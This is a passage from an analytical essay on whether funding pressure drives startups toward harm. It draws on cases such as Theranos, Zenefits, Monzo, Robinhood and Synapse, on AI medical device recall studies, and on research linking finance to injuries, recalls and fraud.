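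Theranos's blood tests often did not give accurate results. Its Edison device never ran more than 12 kinds of test, and Erika Cheung, who worked with it every day, testified that it failed quality checks at an alarming rate. A later laboratory director called it "unsuitable for clinical use", as Courthouse News reports. Theranos told one woman with a healthy pregnancy that she was going to miscarry, told a man without prostate cancer that he had it at a late stage, and wrongly told another customer that she had HIV, though the HIV test did not run on Theranos's own technology. In late 2015 government inspectors found problems in the laboratory that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos later voided every result from the Edison.

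### Fraud and haste

Some of the fraud came long before the September 2013 launch deadline. In April 2010 Holmes sent Walgreens favourable reports on the device, bearing the logos of drug companies that had not approved them. The deadline can't explain those reports, although the company's near-collapse in 2009 might. Holmes later falsely told investors that the military was using the device on medical helicopters.

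Testing patients' blood before validating the tests was a separate decision, and a company could make it without lying to its investors. The verdicts partly reflect this difference. Holmes's jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, while a second jury convicted Balwani of both. The acquittal does not mean the tests were accurate, and neither jury had to decide why Theranos launched when it did. But the lies and the rushed launch were connected, because an honest company would have had to tell Walgreens that its device was not ready and would probably have lost the payment.

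The evidence that a deadline influenced the decision is stronger for Theranos than for Cruise or Uber's ATG. The payment depended on the launch, cash was short, and Holmes cited her promise to Walgreens as the reason for going ahead. Adam Rosendorff, who ran the laboratory at the time, concluded that management cared "more about PR and fundraising than about patient care".

Lack of cash does not explain why Theranos took until about July 2015 to stop using the Edison completely. In October 2014 the DeVos family's investment company had put in $100 million, enough for almost a year at the 2013 rate of spending. When Rosendorff resigned in November 2014, the company replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours that year. By then, withdrawing the device would have exposed what Holmes had told investors, which may have mattered more to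 her than the company's runway.

Venture firms also supplied only a small part of the money. Fortune's *Term Sheet Friday May 4* (2018) lists $150 million from the Walton family, $125 million from Rupert Murdoch and $100 million each from the DeVos and Cox families. Venture funds brought in $70 million, about a tenth of a total that excludes nearly $100 million from earlier investors. Their true share may be higher, since the court's restitution list includes $93.5 million for the firm Peer Ventures Group. Most of the backers were better known for politics, business and finance than for medical startups, according to Fierce Biotech's *Who lost cash in Theranos?* In early 2014 Holmes secured more than 99% of the votes, so no investor could overrule her after that. The documented pressure at the launch came from a customer and a shortage of cash, not from a venture investor on the board.

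### Drug startups that won't give up

Drug companies face a less dramatic choice whenever an early trial gives doubtful results, and there are enough of these companies to compare. Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs from publicly traded companies that entered Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. Of these, 96 came from "early-stage" companies, which had revenue of no more than $30 million and usually only one or two drugs in development. The other 139 came from mature companies.

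Their explanation for the differences they found is that managers with only one drug lose too much by dropping it. In their model, such a manager starts a Phase II trial if

$$pX - I + b \geq A$$

where *p* is the chance that the trial succeeds, *X* the value of success, *I* the cost of the trial, *A* what the company could get for the drug by stopping now, and *b* the manager's personal benefit from carrying on. Shareholders would leave out *b*. Suppose success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $25 million and the drug would sell for $5 million today. Shareholders would want at least a 15% chance of success. A manager who values carrying on at $10 million would accept 10%.

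A manager with no cash, though, must persuade outsiders to pay for the trial, and they will refuse unless *pX* covers its cost, which requires at least a 12.5% chance of success. The model therefore predicts that companies with plenty of cash will push more weak drugs forward, and the results match this prediction.

| Type of company | Phase I drugs | Started Phase II within two years | Of those, started Phase III within three years |
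|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
| Early-stage, less than $30 million in cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Together, the early-stage companies moved 61.4% of their drugs into Phase II, and 13.6% of those went on to Phase III. Their Phase II results were also worse, with tumours shrinking in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% at mature companies. The results changed little after adjusting for each drug's novelty and potential market size.

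Reluctance to give up is probably only part of the explanation. If the early-stage companies had been as selective as the mature ones, and their drugs as good, about 43 of their 96 drugs would have reached Phase II and 15 would have reached Phase III, but only eight reached Phase III. Pushing extra weak drugs into Phase II lowers the success rate, but it shouldn't reduce the number of successes. The early-stage companies may have had weaker drugs to begin with, or they may have been less skilled at running trials. Guedj and Scharfstein also accept that *b* could stand for optimism about a bad drug.

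The most important result for understanding the effect of funding deadlines is that companies with little cash behaved much like mature ones. In the earlier launch example, a shortage of cash pushed the founder to skip validation. Here it seems to have made managers more selective, presumably because they needed money from people who could examine the trial results. Going ahead also meant more testing rather than less. The patients in these trials had agreed to take part, although some received drugs that a more selective company would have dropped.

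Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 drugs from private companies, partly because venture funding raised separate questions. They thought investors who pay in stages might refuse to fund a weak drug, or might push it into a later trial to make the company easier to list on the stock market.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

AI medical devices are a better test of what happens when a company can sell a product without a trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices with the agency's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

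Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The researchers relied on public FDA summaries, which may leave out tests that a company did. Tinglong Dai, the senior researcher on the study, told MedTech Dive that companies skip trials because the FDA doesn't require them.

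Companies listed on a stock market did worse than private ones on both recalls and clinical validation, so the results do not show a simple link between venture funding and safety problems. Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units. Their odds of a recall were 5.9 times those of private companies. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% from large listed companies and 97% from smaller listed ones.

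Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors for faster launches might explain the difference between listed and private companies, but they did not measure this pressure, and they call for more research. Company size could also explain much of the difference. Users have more chances to notice a fault in a device used in thousands of hospitals than in a device used in only ten, and a recall of the more widely used device covers more units. A startup with few customers might have an equally faulty product and no recall. Not all private companies are venture-backed, so even a fair comparison would provide little evidence about venture funding in particular.

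A later study gives weaker support for the link between missing evidence and recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices. Companies recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall than those with published studies. But the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The two studies must cover many of the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

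### What evidence requirements can prevent

Regulators limit the damage from funding pressure most effectively when they require a trial before sale. Of the 59 drugs that early-stage companies moved quickly into Phase II, only 8.5% eventually won FDA approval. The companies may have wasted money on the others, but they could not sell those drugs. A required trial also protects a careful startup from rivals that would otherwise skip testing. But the company needs much more money, which delays useful products and, in Laux's model, gives founders more reason to manipulate their results.

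The weaker requirements for laboratory tests gave Theranos a way to avoid FDA review. From late 2013, the agency told Holmes that the company's tests needed clearance or approval. She agreed to apply but told investors that she was doing so voluntarily, and Theranos kept selling the tests. Laboratory inspections did not quickly make up for the lack of FDA review. Prosecutors say that in 2013 Holmes led inspectors along a route that included only other manufacturers' machines. The inspection that found "immediate jeopardy" came about two years after the launch.

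Lee and colleagues propose either requiring studies on patients before AI devices are cleared or granting clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data. The FDA drafted guidance in 2023 on when a 510(k) application should include clinical data, but had not finalised it when MedTech Dive covered the study. An expiring clearance would let a startup raise money on an early launch and then spend some of it on a trial. Dai has suggested a five-year limit, which seems long when so many recalls come in the first year. An 18-month limit would require many startups to produce the data before their next funding round, when investors could still refuse to fund a device that didn't work.

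## Financial startups that grow faster than their compliance

A bank or an insurance broker needs a licence before it opens, but it can then take on millions of customers without applying again. Its compliance work, such as checking customers' identities, looking for fraud and making sure staff are properly qualified, may not grow as fast.

### Why the gap widens

Suppose a payments startup gains 10% more customers every month while its compliance team grows by 5% a month. If the team can only just cope at the start, the share of its work that it can handle after *n* months is

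$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.10}\right)^n$$

which is 57% after one year and 33% after two. Software can close some of this gap, but only if someone builds it.

The founder could hire faster, and wages are probably not the main obstacle. Say the startup gets 100,000 applications a month, and 3% of applicants give up if they have to answer questions about their job and how they will use the account. After a year, it has 36,000 fewer customers. If investors value the company at $500 per customer, the questions reduce its next valuation by $18 million. Hiring 20 more compliance staff at $100,000 each would cost $2 million a year. Some of the people who give up are criminals or would never have used the account, but an investor who counts customers can't easily tell them apart from the rest.

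Weak checks can also go unnoticed for years, because customers rarely complain that opening an account was too easy.

### Zenefits and the 52-hour course

Zenefits, the insurance startup that Parker Conrad ran, gave away personnel software and earned over 90% of its revenue from commissions on health insurance. Founded in January 2013, it had almost 1,500 employees and more than $20 million in annual recurring revenue by mid-2015. These figures come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2017), which Zenefits and Conrad accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

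California required new insurance brokers to spend 52 hours on an approved course before taking the licensing exam. In June 2013 Conrad gave some employees a small program, known as "the macro", that kept the online course's timer running even if nobody was at the computer. About 100 employees received instructions for it over the next two years, and managers repaired it when it broke. Employees who used it still had to pass the exam.

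If all 100 had skipped the whole course, Zenefits would have saved 5,200 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work, which is very little for a company of its size. The wait for a licence after the exam probably slowed it down more, since it could last weeks or months. Zenefits let employees talk to customers in the meantime. It was also selling in all 50 states by the start of 2014, but did not require any out-of-state licences until 2015. In California, employees who may have lacked the right licence sold nearly 2,000 of about 8,000 policies between January 2014 and November 2015.

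Investors kept paying more for Zenefits during this time. The company completed its Series A in January 2014, raised $66.5 million in a Series B that June, and raised $500 million in a Series C in May 2015 at a post-money valuation of $4.5 billion. A month before the Series C, while answering questions from Washington State's insurance regulator, it found that several of its salespeople were not licensed there. It told investors only that staff "may have" sold without licences. When one investor asked for more detail, Zenefits replied that it was more than 90% compliant and might face fines of $5,000 to $10,000.

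At least 40 state regulators imposed over $11 million in penalties on Zenefits, though they suspended about a third of it. New York's share was $1.2 million, partly for failing to train employees, according to Fortune's *More Trouble For Zenefits Over Unlicensed Insurance Sales* (2017). The SEC added just over $980,000 for misleading investors, its first such action against a private startup worth more than $1 billion, according to Axios' *SEC fines HR software startup Zenefits* (2017).

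Most of this came out only under the threat of publicity. According to the Alaska Division of Insurance's *Stipulated Agreement and Order*, the company's lawyers e-mailed the division in November 2015 to say that the press was about to report on a licensing problem. Conrad resigned the following February. Investors then dropped their claims over the macro in return for a larger share of the company, in a settlement that implied a valuation of about $2 billion. The fall in valuation was much more costly than the fines, although some of it may have had other causes.

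The SEC found that licensing controls "did not keep pace" with growth, but it did not mention pressure from investors. Pressure from the director who urged Conrad to hire five times as many sales representatives does not easily explain the macro, because staff were using it by June 2013, probably before that conversation. Faster hiring could still have led to more unlicensed selling, because every new salesperson had to wait for a licence. Unlike Uber and Airbnb, Zenefits was not openly defying the law, since its own employee handbook required a licence.

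### Monzo and the missing address check

Monzo, an app-based British bank, received its full licence in April 2017. It had 590,000 customers in February 2018 and 5.8 million four years later, while its annual revenue rose from £2.7 million to £154 million. The *Final Notice* (2025) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British banks behave, sets out what went wrong.

The FCA warned Monzo in December 2017 that it knew too little about its customers, including what they planned to use their accounts for. Monzo promised to review this, but in early 2019 it also stopped requiring applicants to prove their address.

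About 20% of Monzo's existing customers had failed the address check, so Monzo decided it was a poor guide to criminality. But among its higher-risk customers, 47% had failed. On those figures, a customer who failed was about three and a half times as likely to be higher-risk as one who passed. Monzo advertised that it didn't check addresses, and people opened accounts giving their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office.

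Other warnings came from inside the bank. In August 2018 Monzo compared almost 70,000 of its customers with a national fraud database and found matches for 8.7% of them, a rate the database's operator considers high. It did not start using the database to screen applicants until July 2020. A compliance report in 2019 called Monzo's failure to ask customers what their accounts were for a "regulatory breach". In the first half of that year, 45% of Monzo's alerts about unusual transactions ended as "undecided".

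By mid-2020, Monzo accounts were receiving a share of reported fraudulent payments that was larger than Monzo's share of British current accounts. Many of the victims presumably banked elsewhere and had no say in whom Monzo accepted as customers, so the harm fell on third parties.

The FCA does not discuss Monzo's fundraising, but press reports from the time make it possible to compare the two.

| Date | Funding round | Controls |
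|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | £85 million at about £1 billion | Head of money-laundering reporting leaves, with only interim cover until April 2020 |
| Early 2019 | None | Monzo drops the address check |
| June 2019 | £113 million at about £2 billion | Internal reports that year criticise customer checks |
| June 2020 | £60 million at about £1.25 billion, a down round | FCA raises concerns, and Monzo restores the address check in July |
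| December 2021 | $500 million at $4.5 billion | FCA restriction on high-risk customers still in force |

Monzo dropped the check between two funding rounds over which its valuation doubled, and restored it a month after a down round. If the main problem had been a shortage of cash, the opposite order would have been more likely. The timing fits Monzo trying to grow quickly while money was easy to raise, then changing course when its regulator insisted. The FCA blames wrong assumptions about customers, an overly reassuring internal review, and a wish to let people open accounts with minimal "friction". The last is a growth motive, but there is no direct evidence that investors asked for it.

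### A licence as a brake

In August 2020, at the FCA's request, Monzo applied for a licence restriction that barred it from opening new accounts for high-risk customers. The restriction lasted until February 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025) treats the case as a sign of how much the FCA relies on such restrictions. A regulator can use such a restriction to limit a company's growth without closing it, which would be harder with a startup that needs no licence.

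Monzo hired many more people to work on financial crime, reviewed 217,000 existing customers, and closed the accounts of about 44,000 of them. It is a reasonable example of a startup that gave up some growth to repair its controls, though under pressure from the FCA. Investors do not seem to have penalized it for this. The December 2021 round, 16 months into the restriction, valued Monzo at well over twice its down-round valuation. However, investors were paying high prices for financial startups in general that year, and Monzo was still gaining ordinary customers quickly, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a startup that stopped growing.

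By June 2022 Monzo had also opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restriction, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. The FCA attributed the breaches to technical flaws and human error, and a law firm that investigated for Monzo found that some key employees did not know the restriction existed.

The FCA's usual formula would have produced a penalty of £805,250 for these breaches, though the affected accounts had brought in about £4.5 million in revenue. The FCA added £10 million, partly because it feared that companies might otherwise decide that growth was worth the risk of breaking a restriction. With the penalty for the earlier failings and a discount for settling, the total fine was £21.1 million.

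Monzo paid the fine more than seven years after the 2017 warning. By then its annual revenue was £1.2 billion, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Fines Monzo $28.5 Million for Accepting ‘Implausible’ Customer Info*, so the fine amounted to about six days' revenue. A founder who has to raise money within 18 months has little reason to worry about a fine that far away. A limit on new customers is much harder to ignore because it takes effect before the next funding round.

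### Robinhood runs short of collateral

Robinhood, an American commission-free stockbroker, relied heavily on software to approve and serve its customers. This let it grow without the usual spending on staff and offices, according to Faegre Drinker's *Robinhood $70 Million FINRA Penalty*. On 2 and 3 March 2020, its app and website failed, locking out every customer while the stock market was swinging wildly. The outage evidently did not deter investors, who put in another $280 million two months later at a valuation of $8.3 billion.

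Robinhood's next crisis came in January 2021, when small investors rushed to buy stock in GameStop, a video game retailer. Share trades then took two days to complete, and a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, required brokers to deposit collateral in case they defaulted in the meantime. It also imposed an extra charge that rose steeply if a broker had little capital relative to the risk in its unfinished trades. Robinhood had left this charge out of its forecasts, although the formula was public.

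On 28 January the clearing house asked Robinhood for $3.7 billion, including the extra charge of $2.2 billion. Robinhood could not pay. It avoided default only because the clearing house waived the extra charge, according to a June 2022 staff report for the House Financial Services Committee. Robinhood also angered many customers by stopping them from buying GameStop and several other shares.

Better forecasting would have helped Robinhood, but perhaps not enough. In 2020, examiners from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, suggested that Robinhood base its stress test on its highest recent collateral charge instead of the charge at the end of the quarter. That would have raised the January 2021 estimate from about $146 million to $600 million, still less than a sixth of what the clearing house demanded. The clearing house had regularly waived the extra charge for other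 brokers in the previous two years, which gave those brokers less reason to hold enough capital to avoid it.

Internal messages show that growth competed with this work for attention. Three days before the crisis, Robinhood sent an essential file to a second clearing house one minute before the deadline. Missing it could have raised that day's collateral from $92 million to as much as $1.9 billion. The same day, Robinhood's leaders wanted operations staff to talk at a company meeting about how to handle rapid growth. One manager asked why, when "things are barely being held together". The next day, a product manager suggested using the GameStop craze to promote Robinhood.

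The committee's staff concluded that Robinhood's culture "prioritized growth above stability", but did not link this to a funding round. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Robinhood replied that the report contained "nothing new" and that the company had made significant improvements.

In this case venture investors also helped fix the problem. Robinhood raised $3.4 billion within days, from firms including Ribbit Capital, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. Robinhood (2021) said the money would "fuel record customer growth", but its chief executive, Tenev (2021), told Congress that the company had raised it so customers could trade normally again. Both explanations were probably true. A broker's capital is itself a safeguard, so the same money can pay for growth and make the company safer, which is rarely true of a robotaxi company.

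On 30 June 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million for the March 2020 outages and other supervisory failures. Together these made up the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever ordered. A month later Robinhood went public at a value of more than $30 billion, over 400 times that total. Its funded accounts had grown from 12.5 million to 18 million in the first three months of 2021, according to Renaissance Capital's *Robinhood Markets raises $2.1 billion* (2021). In 2025 FINRA penalised Robinhood again, for failings that included weak controls against money laundering.

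### Synapse and the limits of repayment

Financial harm is easier to repair than physical harm. Robinhood could compensate customers for an outage, and Monzo could go back and check customers it had already accepted, but Uber could not undo Elaine Herzberg's death. Launching early and fixing problems later is therefore more defensible for a financial startup, provided it can find the people it harmed and afford to repay them.

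Synapse, a San Francisco startup, connected financial apps to partner banks. The banks held the customers' money, and Synapse kept records of who owned what. Andreessen Horowitz led a $33 million round for the company in 2019. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and the next month more than 100,000 people lost access to their savings because its records did not match the banks'. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall because no bank had failed.

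The missing control was a regular check that the two sets of records agreed. The partner banks had licences, regulators and a duty to know whose money they held, which should have provided a second safeguard. But the money was spread across several banks, and they relied on Synapse to keep track of it. Fast growth explains less here than at Monzo, since Synapse was losing business and laying off staff in 2023. A company in that position may struggle to pay for careful bookkeeping, but it is unclear whether a lack of cash caused the mismatch.

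Even a company with plenty of cash can't undo some financial harm. Compensation doesn't recover money that criminals have already laundered and spent, and a family that can't access its savings may miss a rent payment long before anyone repays the money.

### Old banks fail too

Established banks also break these rules. The Monzo fine was the tenth that the FCA had imposed on a bank over financial crime controls in four years. The FCA had earlier taken action against Barclays and Deutsche Bank, which had no venture investors. Metro Bank, which the FCA fined in 2024, had been on the stock market since 2016. Compliance failures can therefore happen without venture funding, and fast growth may matter more than how it is funded.

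A list of fines cannot show whether venture-backed companies fail at compliance more often, because it leaves out comparable companies that were not fined and doesn't account for which ones regulators choose to investigate. But a startup's controls can become inadequate simply because it gains customers and products, whereas a large bank can neglect its controls for decades while its business hardly changes. In 2016, before Monzo offered current accounts, an outside consultant judged its policies against money laundering "adequate based on the size and complexity of the bank". That may well have been correct, but four years later Monzo had millions of customers and needed another review, this time ordered by the FCA.

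## What data on many companies show about finance and harm

Studies of many companies can include startups that ran short of cash and hurt nobody, which lists of fines and accounts of famous failures such as Theranos leave out. However, the best data on physical harm come from large, established companies, while studies of startups mostly measure fraud or social responsibility.

### Cash shortages and workplace injuries

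In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury logs from a government survey with the accounts of 2,251 companies listed on the American stock market between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. For a company with 1,000 workers and an average injury rate, that means about 44 injuries a year instead of 41.

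The link with cash reserves, the closest measure in these data to a startup's runway, was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time.

The link with debt could have other causes. A badly run company may injure its workers and run up debts, and a fast-growing one may use up its cash while its new staff are still learning the job. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. The table scales each result to a change in annual cash flow of about 15% of a company's assets.

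| Event | Companies affected | Estimated change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer | Not statistically clear in one check that matched workplaces by industry |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the freeze |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil companies, at their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% fewer when oil money came in | Only 150 workplaces, belonging to 19 companies |

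Unrelated flaws are unlikely to have pushed all three results in the same direction. The credit freeze is the most relevant event for startups because it resembles running out of cash in a bad funding market, but its comparison groups were the least alike.

The people hurt in this study were employees, and an employer pays for part of that harm through higher wages and lost working time. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company roughly $99,000. A company may pay much less for hurting a stranger, so a cash shortage could have a larger effect on third-party harm. The size of the effect may also differ at startups, because a factory manager who is short of money can put off a repair, while the dangerous choice at a startup is more often about when to launch.

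Product recalls are a closer measure of the harm a startup might do to its customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Some of their tests used two sudden industry-wide drops in cash flow, so the result does not rest only on comparing well-run companies with badly run ones.

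A recall happens only if someone notices the fault and the company acts on it. A company close to failure has a reason to delay, so recall counts could understate the effect of financial distress. But being short of cash does not always make companies less careful. Cancer drug developers with little cash were more selective than richer ones of the same type.

### Owners who made workplaces safer

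Investors can also make a company safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that after buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007, annual injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% relative to a comparison group. The study compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry. The improvement appeared in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth. The evidence about debt would lead one to expect more injuries after a buyout, because private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money.

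Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations after buyouts, which suggests that the fall in injuries was not just underreporting. The probability that they found a serious violation fell by 22% to 29%. Companies are also unlikely to have reduced injuries by eliminating dangerous jobs, because the job cuts after buyouts were mainly at the safer workplaces.

Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information at every level of the company and concentrated on its main business. Some owners explicitly aimed to reduce injuries. Injuries also fell more at companies that stock analysts and short-term shareholders had previously watched closely, which suggests that relief from quarterly earnings pressure helped. The improvement was smaller where the buyout involved more debt, which is consistent with Cohn and Wardlaw's result. Borrowing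 seems to make workplaces more dangerous, but the other changes after a buyout outweighed this effect.

Venture investors are less able to do the same. A private equity owner controls the company and can order changes, while a venture firm usually owns a minority stake and has a director who visits for an hour or two a week. The private equity owner can also see quickly whether the changes are working. The average workplace in the buyout study had 448 employees, which at the usual rate means about 30 injuries a year. A startup with a dozen robotaxis may have no serious accidents for years, even if it is careless.

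Startups are also already private, so venture money cannot relieve them of stock market pressure. *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), an earlier draft of the buyout paper, reported that injuries did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. That sample was much smaller, and the later version presents the comparison with caution.

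### Fraud at venture-backed companies

The largest study of misconduct at startups is about fraud. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Dyck and colleagues used enforcement actions, private lawsuits and a few news reports to collect 614 cases involving American venture-backed companies founded since 2000. They count plausible allegations as fraud, including 85 lawsuits that courts dismissed or plaintiffs withdrew.

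Detected fraud is rare at venture-backed companies. Of those that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% faced an allegation. The share committing fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. The rate fell over the same period at companies owned by private equity firms, so tougher enforcement in general probably doesn't explain the rise.

Dyck and colleagues compared venture-backed companies with others in a sample of 4,094 that had just listed on the stock market. Within two years of listing, 8.6% of the venture-backed companies faced a shareholder fraud class action that survived dismissal, compared with 3.4% of the others. After adjusting for industry, year, size and revenue growth, the gap was 4.4 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 54% is this adjusted gap divided by the average rate for all the newly listed companies in the comparison. The gap comes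 almost entirely from 2013 onwards. Between 2002 and 2012 there was no statistically clear difference.

The study also tracked about 79,000 venture-backed companies from their founding to see which were more prone to fraud. Fraud was 88% more likely to begin under boards that founders controlled than under boards where investors had control or shared it. The risk was still small, with a fraud beginning in about one in 1,500 company-years. Since founders controlled roughly half the boards, the 88% difference implies about nine frauds per 10,000 company-years under founder control and five otherwise.

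This result supports the older theory that investors restrain founders. But founders who intend to deceive investors may also insist on keeping control, which would produce the same pattern. Dyck and colleagues partly address this by comparing the same company at different times. This rules out explanations based on a founder's fixed character, but not the possibility that the founder's plans changed. They describe the analysis as correlational, but in a post for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, they go further and call venture fraud the "predictable outcome" of a market that makes founders hard to monitor.

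Dyck and colleagues also found that a 10% higher valuation was associated with a 28% higher likelihood of fraud, while raising 10% more money was associated with an increase of only 2.4%. They think a high valuation commits founders to growth that they then feel pressure to show. A high valuation also makes a company a more attractive target for lawsuits, and the study can't fully separate the two effects.

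Startups that raised their first round in a hot market, when investors were paying high prices across their industry, were also more likely to commit fraud later. The February paper estimates the increase at 27% for a typical rise in market valuations (one standard deviation), or 139% with a method meant to isolate cause and effect. A TechCrunch article that StrictlyVC reprinted gives 19% for the later version of the paper. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. Money is easy to raise in a hot market, so this finding fits Zenefits and Monzo, which cut corners while investors were eager, better than it fits a founder with two months of cash left.

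In the six years after being accused, founders started about as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused. Some of their former investors may have become warier, however. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, a study of scam startups, found that venture firms that had been cheated made fewer investments in new startups. If accused founders can still raise money elsewhere, honest founders may lose some of the funding those firms would have provided.

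The revised abstract by Dyck and colleagues covers 654 startups and keeps the main conclusions, but omits the 54% and 88% figures. Relying heavily on either figure would be unwise.

### Who gets caught, and for what

All of these fraud figures count only detected cases. Suppose the true fraud rate is 4% among both venture-backed startups and other startups, but investigators catch half the frauds at venture-backed companies, because they are better known, and only a quarter at the others. The recorded rates would be 2% and 1%, so venture funding would appear to double the risk of fraud even though it had no effect.

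Comparing newly listed companies reduces this problem, because they all face the same disclosure rules and the same lawyers looking for clients. It may not remove the problem, because shareholders tend to sue after a share price falls and the comparison doesn't adjust for how much prices moved. It also leaves out the great majority of startups, which never list, including those that cut corners and closed and those that closed because they refused to cut corners.

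Selection is also a problem because venture firms don't choose companies at random. They look for ambitious founders with new technology and uncertain markets, and such founders might exaggerate more regardless of who funded them. Dyck and colleagues tried to address this by using the amount of venture capital available in a company's home state when it was founded, which individual founders have little influence over. The gap in fraud did not shrink. This is useful evidence, but states with a lot of venture capital, such as California, may also differ in business culture.

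Even a complete count of fraud would be a poor guide to safety, because the victims in known cases are mostly investors. Investors were among the victims in 89% of the cases from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the general public in only 6.5%, although the public was among the victims in 22% of criminal cases. About 70% of the commission cases involved false statements about finances, and 24% involved false statements about products. For example, JPMorgan's lawsuit alleged that Frank, a student finance startup, told the bank it had about 4.25 million users when it had closer to 300,000, a serious allegation that didn't involve a danger to anyone's health.

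Companies can also endanger people without deceiving anyone. Uber's self-driving unit could have fully informed its owners when it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the change would not have appeared in any fraud database. Fraud and danger to people overlap mainly when a company lies about whether its product works, as Theranos did.

In *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley*, Weiss and Radoynovska (2026) analysed court records from Silicon Valley startups and founders prosecuted between 2000 and 2023. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's blog post *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (2026), the sample covered 12 startups and 27 court cases. The founders built what Weiss and Radoynovska call façades, which made a struggling company look like a fast-growing one. The further a company fell short of what outsiders expected, the more elaborate its façade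 became.

This sounds much like window dressing that escalated, and Weiss told TechCrunch that people who set unreasonable growth expectations share the blame. But the study covers only founders whom prosecutors pursued. Many others must have faced an equally wide gap and admitted it to their investors, accepted a down round or closed the company. Without them, the records can show how founders deceived people, but not how often missing a target leads to deception.

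### Social responsibility and public statements

Research on social responsibility covers more ordinary behaviour. Khoury, Alakent and Goktan found that venture-backed companies had worse social responsibility records than other companies and improved more slowly, according to Portland State University's *New PSU study spotlights the dark side of venture capitalist funding*. Companies whose investors had a stated commitment to responsible investment did significantly better. These investors may have improved the companies or simply picked responsible ones.

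Social responsibility in this sense includes fair wages, labour policies and carbon emissions, so a company could score well and still sell a dangerous product. Other studies disagree with one another. *Venture Capital Backing and ESG Disclosure in Private Firms* (2026) cites one in which companies' records improved after their venture investors left, and another in which venture or private equity backing improved the records of small and medium-sized companies.

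The disclosure study measures what companies publish about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. It covers 7,303 venture-backed companies and 29,495 other private companies in the United States from 2013 to 2023. The researchers counted how often 67 ESG terms appeared in one archived copy of each company's homepage per year. Venture-backed companies at first used fewer of these terms than the others, but they gradually caught up and used about 11% more in their sixth or later funding rounds.

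A company can easily add a paragraph about safety to its homepage, so such language is weak evidence of how it behaves. Companies without venture backing used 39% more ESG language in the year before they listed on the stock market, which looks like an effort to impress new investors. Venture-backed companies showed no such increase, perhaps because they had been presenting themselves to investors for years.

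### A study of funding dates and accidents

None of these studies compares the dates when startups needed money with the dates when they took risks. Researchers would need much better financial data than a list of funding rounds to do this. Commercial databases record when a round closed and roughly how much it raised, but private companies rarely publish the monthly figures needed to work out their runway. Their investors usually have these figures. Researchers would also need to know the conditions attached to any tranches and the milestones that founders expected to show in the next round.

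A dataset linking finance to harm would need the date and severity of each incident and a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or patients tested. Otherwise, a company that doubled its fleet would look more reckless just for driving more. The dataset would also need the dates of safety decisions, because a company's finances can change between a decision and an accident. A startup might remove its safety driver in month 10, raise money in month 12 and have its first serious crash in month 20, when it has plenty of cash. Some of the incident records should come from insurers, hospitals or inspectors, because a startup that is raising money has a strong incentive to hide accidents.

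The funding downturn of 2022 offers a fairer test than comparing the months before and after a funding round, because founders choose when to raise money and often do it just after a success. Cohn and Wardlaw used the credit freeze in a similar way. Some startups had raised money in late 2021 and could wait out the downturn. Others in the same industry had last raised in 2020 and needed money just as investors pulled back. If the two groups had similar incident rates before the downturn but different rates during it, that would be decent evidence that the shortage of cash caused the difference.

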